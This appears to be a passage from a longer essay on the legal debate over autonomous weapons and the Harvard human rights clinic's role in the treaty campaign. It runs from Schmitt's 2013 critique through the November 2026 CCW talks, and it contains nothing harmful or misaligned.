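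The first legal critics replied within a week. Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, two American law professors, objected to a treaty against technology that was still developing (Anderson and Waxman (2012), in *Human Rights Watch Report on Killer Robots, and Our Critique*). They expected autonomy to arrive in small steps, with no obvious point at which to forbid it. Anderson later wrote on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, that they doubted that Human Rights Watch could predict technology so far ahead, or that human empathy outweighs fear in battle. Benjamin Wittes, who edited the site that carried their critique, was blunter. He asked in his title whether Human Rights Watch preferred disproportionate and indiscriminate humans to "Discriminating and Proportionate Robots" (Wittes (2012), in *Does Human Rights Watch Prefer Disproportionate and Indiscriminate Humans*).

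The fullest legal reply came from Michael Schmitt of the US Naval War College, who had already argued in print with Docherty and her colleagues over the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, published by a Harvard law journal, Schmitt (2013) called the proposed ban "insupportable as a matter of law, policy, and operational good sense".

The clinic answered him and the others in Human Rights Watch's *Advancing the Debate on Killer Robots* (2014), which responds to 12 objections in turn. According to the clinic's website, three students, Evelyn Kachaje, Joseph Klingler and Yukti Choudhary, helped Docherty draft it. Human Rights Watch and the clinic released it in Geneva in May 2014, during the first meeting of CCW members on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2016) expanded the list to 16 objections.

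Schmitt's main objection was that the report confused unlawful weapons with unlawful uses of lawful ones. A weapon that cannot tell a soldier from a civilian is still lawful if it can be used where it would not harm civilians, such as against tanks in a remote desert or a warship far from shipping lanes. The clinic replied that defenders of cluster munitions had also talked about empty deserts, and armies had then fired the weapons into towns. Schmitt is right about the existing law. The clinic's reply is a good reason to make new law, which is what the clinic wanted, but it does not support the report's claim that these weapons could not comply with existing law.

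On proportionality, Schmitt conceded that machines were unlikely to assess military advantage well in the near future, but he suggested that people could do it for them beforehand. An officer would set a low ceiling on civilian harm for, say, destroying one tank, and the software could raise it if it found a group of tanks. The students and Docherty replied that deciding to send a weapon out is different from deciding to attack. The officer who sets the ceiling has to rely on a programmer's predictions about situations that neither of them has seen. How much this matters depends on how long the weapon operates alone and how far it travels, and neither side quantified that.

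Schmitt also pointed out that *Losing Humanity* had left out the duty to take precautions in attack. This duty requires commanders to choose the means least likely to harm civilians if it offers the same military advantage. They could therefore use an autonomous weapon only when no other available weapon would achieve the same result with less civilian harm. He argued that a ban would sometimes force them to use a weapon that was worse for civilians. The clinic answered that some armies would ignore the duty, which is true, but those armies might ignore a ban too. Its better argument was that a ban on production would leave fewer autonomous weapons to misuse.

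Both sides cited evidence on how emotion affects soldiers, but it doesn't settle whether compassion saves more civilians than fear and rage kill. Schmitt cited Rwanda and the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew misread a computer that correctly showed the aircraft climbing. The clinic cited research on soldiers' reluctance to kill, including a claim that only 15 to 20 percent of American troops fired at the enemy in the Second World War, a figure historians have long disputed.

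The critics' last major objection was that a ban was premature. The clinic pointed out that states had adopted the CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers before any army had deployed them. Schmitt thought this was a poor precedent because armies could get much the same benefit from lasers that dazzle temporarily. Nobody yet knew whether autonomous weapons had a similar substitute.

### What would change with a very capable machine

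Much of the 2012 case depends on what machines cannot do. If a weapon could recognise the mother's fear and the children's game as reliably as a good soldier, the argument from distinction would fail and the arguments from proportionality would weaken. Docherty's claim that machines could never read intentions was reasonable in 2012, but AI models can now describe what people in a picture are doing and suggest why. Doing so in combat, against an enemy trying to deceive the system, is much harder, but whether machines can do it is a question for testing, and the answer may change.

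Better programming could address only part of the argument from compassion. Designers could program a weapon to hold fire when a child points a gun at it, since a machine has no life to lose by waiting. But they could also program it to obey a dictator without hesitation, and a more capable weapon would only be more useful to him.

The concern that autonomous weapons would make it easier to go to war also grows as the weapons become more capable. But the clinic weakened this concern in 2014 by arguing that remotely operated drones already protect soldiers about as well as autonomous weapons would. If that is right, removing the remote operator would make leaders only slightly more tempted to go to war.

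The accountability gap would remain, but it would be narrower than the report suggested. Schmitt and the clinic agreed that a commander who sends a weapon into a crowd knowing it cannot identify civilians is guilty of a war crime. They disagreed about unforeseeable errors by a weapon that everyone had prepared properly. The law seldom punishes a soldier's honest mistake either, so the gap mainly covers acts that would be crimes if a person committed them. A more capable weapon should commit fewer of these acts, but the victims of each would still have nobody to hold responsible.

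The moral objection would hold despite almost any improvement in the technology. The 2014 paper says that handing life-and-death decisions to machines would be deeply problematic even if machines made those decisions better than people. It quotes Christof Heyns, Alston's successor at the UN, who wrote that machines "lack morality and mortality". It also cites a 2013 poll of 1,000 Americans in which 68 percent of those with an opinion opposed the weapons.

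Wittes's question is hardest to answer here. If the machines killed fewer civilians, a ban on moral grounds would lead to more civilian deaths, and *Losing Humanity* had named the protection of civilians as its primary concern. Someone who only counts casualties cannot accept that result, though it can be acceptable to someone who thinks being killed by a machine's decision is wrong in itself. The clinic has since given more room to the view that such killing is inherently wrong. Human Rights Watch's *Urgent Need for Treaty on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) rests the case largely on human rights.

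### The forecast after fourteen years

In 2012 Docherty reported predictions that fully autonomous weapons could arrive within 20 to 30 years. According to the press release, some experts expected them sooner, and the report cited a British defence ministry estimate that fully autonomous swarms could be available in 2025.

The first uses seem to have come well before 2032. An opinion article, Inter Press Service's *Killer Robots* (2025), reported that autonomous weapons were in use in Ukraine. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) carried activists' statements in November that drones able to strike targets independently had appeared in a few conflict zones but had not been widely rolled out. Both are weak sources for a technical claim, because an outside observer can seldom tell whether an operator approved a strike.

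A change of definition also accounts for part of the apparent speed. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* now defines autonomous weapons systems as those that select and apply force to targets based on sensor processing rather than human input, and accepts that some have existed for years. The Israeli Harpy, which flies to an area, searches for enemy radar signals and destroys their source, appears in the 2012 report only as a precursor but qualifies as an autonomous weapons system under the newer definition. Anderson and Waxman had similarly noted in 2012 that such weapons were already possible in some very limited forms.

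Docherty also predicted that advanced armies would probably field these weapons before anyone knew whether a machine could reason like a person. The accounts from 2025 and 2026 are consistent with that, since they describe drones that can find and hit a target but don't mention any that can judge whether the attack is lawful.

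## Students in the autonomous weapons project since 2013

Docherty has worked on the campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons since it began, and more than a dozen classes have graduated from Harvard Law School in that time. Students enrol by the semester, so those working on the campaign have kept changing. Their part is easiest to see in 2014 and hardest in the last two years.

### How a team works

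Students don't need the instructors' permission to join the clinic. It also takes students from the LLM, a one-year master's degree in law, according to Harvard Law School's fall 2026 catalogue entry, *International Human Rights Clinic*. In its guide for applicants, the clinic offered three, four or five credits for project work and two more for an accompanying seminar (International Human Rights Clinic, 2025).

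Each team meets its supervisor for at least two hours a week, and students usually write something for every meeting. They also talk regularly with the partner organisation. Docherty began in 2005 with eight projects and 16 students. Harvard Law School says students in the seminar study past cases, act out situations and criticise one another's projects. In fall 2025 they could choose a seminar on armed conflict and civilian protection, but the school's entry for fall 2026 lists only a general course on human rights lawyering. A student can therefore join a weapons project without having studied the laws of war.

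Most accounts of what students learn and achieve come from Harvard. In a profile published by the law school's Human Rights Program, Nicolette Boehland, one of the students who lobbied in Geneva in 2011, described investigating torture and mass hangings in a Syrian prison for Amnesty International and said she was copying the methods Docherty had taught her. Harvard Law School also quotes praise for Docherty from Miriam Struyk of PAX and Steve Goose, but both had campaigned alongside her. Alumni like Boehland are good sources on the training, but they can't establish how much the clinic influenced governments. Blank and Kaye, professors at other universities, write that clinics in this field let students take a direct part in developing and applying the law. Blank directs such a clinic at Emory University.

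### Geneva, May 2014

More than 400 delegates came to Geneva in May 2014 for the first meeting of CCW members on autonomous weapons. The clinic and Human Rights Watch released two reports that week. The first, Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* (2014), came out on Monday, before the meeting opened. The second was the reply to 12 objections to a ban. According to the International Human Rights Clinic, three students had helped Docherty draft it, and two of them attended the talks: Joseph Klingler, who was graduating that year, and Evelyn Kachaje, who had a year left. The third, Yukti Choudhary, was an LLM student.

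The reply gave sympathetic diplomats an answer to each argument they were likely to hear. *Shaking the Foundations* dealt with policing. A soldier in war may shoot an enemy fighter who poses no immediate danger, but a police officer may use lethal force only as a last resort to protect life, and only as much force as the threat requires. A robot that was lawful on a battlefield could therefore be unlawful in policing, for example where an officer might have talked someone into putting down a knife.

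The human rights argument also affected where governments might negotiate. The CCW deals with armed conflict, so a treaty made there might not cover police robots. Christof Heyns had raised the subject at the UN Human Rights Council in 2013, and the General Assembly could consider war and policing together.

Nobody can trace a government's decision to the students' work that week in May 2014. Governments were only exchanging views and had no draft to amend, whereas in Dublin in 2008 and Geneva in 2011 students had argued over particular clauses.

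### The nuclear ban treaty in 2017

Four students worked on a treaty text in 2017, after the UN General Assembly had ordered negotiations on a ban on nuclear weapons. They worked with Docherty and Anna Crowe, who had been one of the students in Geneva in 2011 and had since joined the clinic's staff. The team gave legal advice to the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, a coalition that won the Nobel Peace Prize that year.

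The students researched precedents and wrote papers before the talks. The team concentrated on "positive obligations", which require governments to act, not only to refrain from using a weapon. It wanted members to help people harmed by the past use or testing of nuclear weapons and to clean up contaminated land. The treaty that 122 countries adopted in July includes both duties. No nuclear-armed state has joined, but the duties still apply in Kazakhstan and Kiribati, which have joined and where other countries tested nuclear bombs.

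Docherty gave this account to Daniel Moubayed, a clinic student, in her 2019 interview with Harvard Law School. The provisions are in the treaty, but the team's responsibility for them is less certain, since it worked closely with governments and other organisations that also wanted them. Still, this is much stronger evidence of influence than anything from the autonomous weapons talks. Unlike the 2014 team, the nuclear team had a mandate to negotiate and a majority that could outvote objectors.

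### What the 2018 initiative added

Docherty launched the Armed Conflict and Civilian Protection Initiative in March 2018 with a conference of dozens of experts. The International Human Rights Clinic announced plans for a formal track for students who wanted careers in civilian protection. The track would add training, an alumni network, and money for internships and fellowships to the existing courses and projects.

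By October 2019 the Initiative had built a database of career resources and brought alumni to campus to give advice. Nicolette Waldman, a 2013 graduate who had spent the spring there as a senior clinical fellow, was helping set up a mentoring scheme. Docherty still called the formal track a long-term hope.

The mentoring scheme now matches students with alumni in the field. The International Human Rights Clinic's *The Armed Conflict & Civilian Protection Initiative* also lists occasional training in interviewing people in conflict zones and documenting weapons use from open-source data. Students help run a website on humanitarian disarmament and its blog. The description lists no formal track, so that part of the plan may have lapsed.

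### Accountability and the laser precedent

After 2014 the clinic and Human Rights Watch addressed the arguments of *Losing Humanity* one at a time. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) is about how hard it is to hold anyone criminally or civilly responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. Under American law, a victim could lose a civil suit even after proving that the software was faulty. A manufacturer generally escapes liability for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the company disclosed the dangers it knew about. A separate rule shields contractors from claims by people whom American forces attack.

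The same rules protect the maker of an ordinary missile, but somebody normally chose that missile's target, and a prosecutor can ask why. If the machine chose the target unpredictably, both the criminal case and the civil suit may fail. The accountability argument is strongest when it covers criminal and civil liability together.

In November 2015 the clinic and Human Rights Watch published *Precedent for Preemption*, about the CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers. The clinic had already cited the protocol in its reply to the critics. CCW members agreed by consensus on the protocol, which prohibits the use and transfer of lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently.

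The protocol has limits as a model for a ban on autonomous weapons. It covers a narrow class of devices and lets armies keep their laser range finders and target designators. Armies can add autonomy to a drone, a tank or a ship, sometimes by changing only the software. A ban on autonomous weapons would therefore require armies to give up more, and inspectors would find it harder to tell a forbidden weapon from a permitted one.

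Human Rights Watch's *Reviewing the Record* (2019) lists later reports, including one from April 2016 on meaningful human control, the standard campaigners want for every use of force. Another report, from August 2018, has 46 pages on the Martens Clause. The 2016 report was more important to the campaign's next demands.

### From a ban to a treaty with two parts

In 2012, Docherty called for a preemptive ban on fully autonomous weapons. *New Weapons, Proven Precedent*, which the clinic and Human Rights Watch published in October 2020, instead set out the elements of a wider treaty and found models for them in existing law. Docherty restated the proposal in Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025). The treaty would create a general duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force. Because this duty concerns what people do, it would also cover future technology. The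 treaty would also prohibit systems that by their nature operate without meaningful human control and systems that target people, and it would regulate all other autonomous weapons systems.

The new structure solved a problem of definition. In 2012 Docherty had to call the Phalanx gun "automatic" to keep it out of the ban. The later proposal uses the broader definition based on sensor data, which includes the Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome missile defence. A complete ban on such a broad category would have outlawed defences that no government would give up, whereas regulations meant the treaty could cover these systems and still permit them.

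In May 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross took a similar position, recommending that autonomous weapons be prohibited if they are unpredictable or target people, and regulated otherwise. Human Rights Watch reported that by the end of that year many governments wanted a comparable mix of prohibitions and regulation.

The proposal is stricter than the 2012 demand in one respect, though it appears more permissive. It would outlaw a drone that picked out people by their body heat, even if an operator was watching and could call it off. The 2012 ban would have allowed that drone, provided that the supervision was real. Under the proposal, a drone that hunts enemy radars could be lawful if its operators understood it and limited where and how long it flew.

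The weak point is meaningful human control, because whether a weapon is banned or only regulated now depends on it. Docherty's definition requires that operators understand the system, that the technology be predictable and let them intervene, and that there be limits on the area, the time and the types of target. None of these requirements is given as a number, so a treaty that only repeated the general standard would let an army judge its own compliance, and it could call an hour over a city a tight limit.

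The clinic also changed its view of where a treaty should be negotiated. *Crunch Time on Killer Robots*, published with Human Rights Watch on 1 December 2021, argued for a new treaty and compared possible forums for negotiating it. The CCW's review conference that month failed to start negotiations. In an interview for the clinic soon afterwards, Foote and Docherty discussed the students' contribution to the campaign, and Docherty concluded that the CCW was the wrong forum.

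The clinic and Human Rights Watch developed the alternatives in a November 2022 paper. Willing states could negotiate on their own, as they had on cluster munitions, or the General Assembly could open negotiations, as it had on nuclear weapons. Either way, Docherty wanted a shared purpose, firm deadlines, decisions by vote and a place for campaigners in the negotiations.

### A Hazard to Human Rights

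The 2025 report returned to the subject of *Shaking the Foundations* and added peaceful assembly, discrimination and privacy to the original three concerns. Docherty argues that a machine would struggle to tell peaceful protesters from violent ones, and that people might stay at home out of fear of the machine.

Her best evidence on discrimination is a test of an AI model that a weapon might use. The model would have used force against a person travelling backwards in a wheelchair, because it predicted that wheelchairs would move forwards. More data only increased the model's confidence in its mistake. One test can't show that every system would fail this way, but it shows that collecting more examples doesn't always correct an error.

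The privacy argument is less convincing. Docherty says that training these weapons would require mass surveillance, and that this surveillance would be unlawful partly because it serves no legitimate aim. But she considers the aim illegitimate largely because the weapons would violate other rights, so someone who rejects her other arguments has little reason to accept this one. She also still thinks a machine is unlikely ever to interpret people as well as a person does.

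The clinic and Human Rights Watch handed out copies of the report at the General Assembly's first meeting on autonomous weapons, held in New York on 12 and 13 May 2025. According to Human Rights Watch's news release *UN* (2025), officials from 96 countries attended, including at least two dozen countries that don't belong to the CCW.

### Student work in 2025 and 2026

Students' contributions are harder to identify. Docherty researched and wrote *A Hazard to Human Rights*, and its acknowledgments credit Human Rights Watch staff with research, drafting and editing but name no students. The clinic's guide for applicants lists the autonomous weapons treaty among its projects for 2024–25, so some students probably worked on it. The stories the clinic published about students that year are about other work, such as helping Roma families poisoned by lead in UN camps in Kosovo. Shayna Toh, who worked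 on a treaty against trade in equipment used for torture, also travelled to New York and attended a forum of disarmament campaigners.

In May 2026 the clinic published a 20-page guide for disarmament campaigners, and in September it published a report with Human Rights Watch on white phosphorus, an incendiary substance that Israeli forces had recently used in Lebanon. In October Sofia Fruet of the Initiative wrote about the autumn's meetings on autonomous weapons and cluster munitions for the website that students help run. None of this shows what any student did on autonomous weapons, and no students are named for 2026 as the three drafters were for 2014.

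The clinic also faced political pressure at home. On 11 April 2025 the Trump administration sent Harvard a list of demands as a condition of continued federal funding. The letter from the U.S. federal government (2025) lists the clinic among the programs that "most fuel antisemitic harassment or reflect ideological capture", which an outside auditor was to examine. It gives no evidence against the clinic in particular and does not mention its weapons work. The administration also demanded that Harvard reduce the power of faculty "more committed to activism than scholarship". Henry Steiner had tried to dispel much the same suspicion in the 1980s.

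The Trump administration's demand letter to Harvard named the clinic, according to *Student Orgs, Human Rights Clinic Named in Trump’s Demand Letter to Harvard* in The Harvard Law Record, the law school's student newspaper. Harvard rejected the demands, putting almost $9 billion in federal funding at risk, according to The Times of Israel's *Harvard defies Trump call for changes in policy on antisemitism* (2025). Some officials later said the letter may have been sent by mistake, according to The Times of Israel's *Trump officials claim letter that sparked Harvard clash was sent erroneously* (2025). The clinic was still enrolling students and publishing reports in autumn 2026.

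### The Geneva talks of 2026

Docherty kept working at the CCW despite her doubts about it. Varella (2026) reported that its expert group on autonomous weapons met in March 2026, near the end of the group's three-year mandate. The group met again in September, and Docherty addressed it for Human Rights Watch on 1 September. In her speech, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Human Rights Watch, 2026), she urged governments to adopt the group's draft text as it stood or in a stronger form.

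The draft combined prohibitions with regulations. It required a responsible chain of command and limits on targets, time, space and the number of attacks. Only a person could change the system's targets or mission, and somebody had to be able to switch it off. The draft did not prohibit systems that target people, one of the two bans Docherty had sought since 2020. She said that ban could wait for negotiations. Leaving it out was a reasonable compromise if negotiations followed, since governments can strengthen a weak text once they start bargaining over it.

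Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed negotiating a protocol by the end of 2027. On 23 October a Peruvian ambassador, Elmer Schialer, suggested a slower timetable, with 15 days of talks in each of the next two years and a draft protocol in 2028. Six days later 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Midway through the CCW's review conference in November, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 governments in favour of binding law (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

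The conference worked by consensus, so those numbers did not decide the outcome. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, blocked formal negotiations all week and kept out observers, including the European Union. Delegates met informally to get around the block. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats said that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*).

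The objectors have mainly argued that international humanitarian law already covers these weapons. India, Russia and the United States took that position in 2021, and the United States preferred to exchange best practices. ABC News reported that Russia and the United States also want more freedom to develop such weapons.

The clinic has maintained since 2012 that fully autonomous weapons could not comply with existing law. If that is right, existing law already forbids their use, and a new agreement may seem unnecessary. The clinic and Human Rights Watch replied in 2021 that disagreement among governments shows a need to clarify the law, but governments disagree about many rules, so this doesn't prove much. A better answer is that existing law applies to each attack but leaves every army to decide how much human control is enough, and only a new agreement could set a common minimum.

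Negotiators announced a deal at 4:30 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. The CCW's 128 members will "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons, and the expert group will report back in 2028. The decision leaves open whether the instrument will be legally binding and gives no mandate to negotiate a treaty. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement", while Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". Austria, Belgium, Brazil and Ireland had softened their demands in the final hours because, a Brazilian diplomat said, they feared leaving with nothing.
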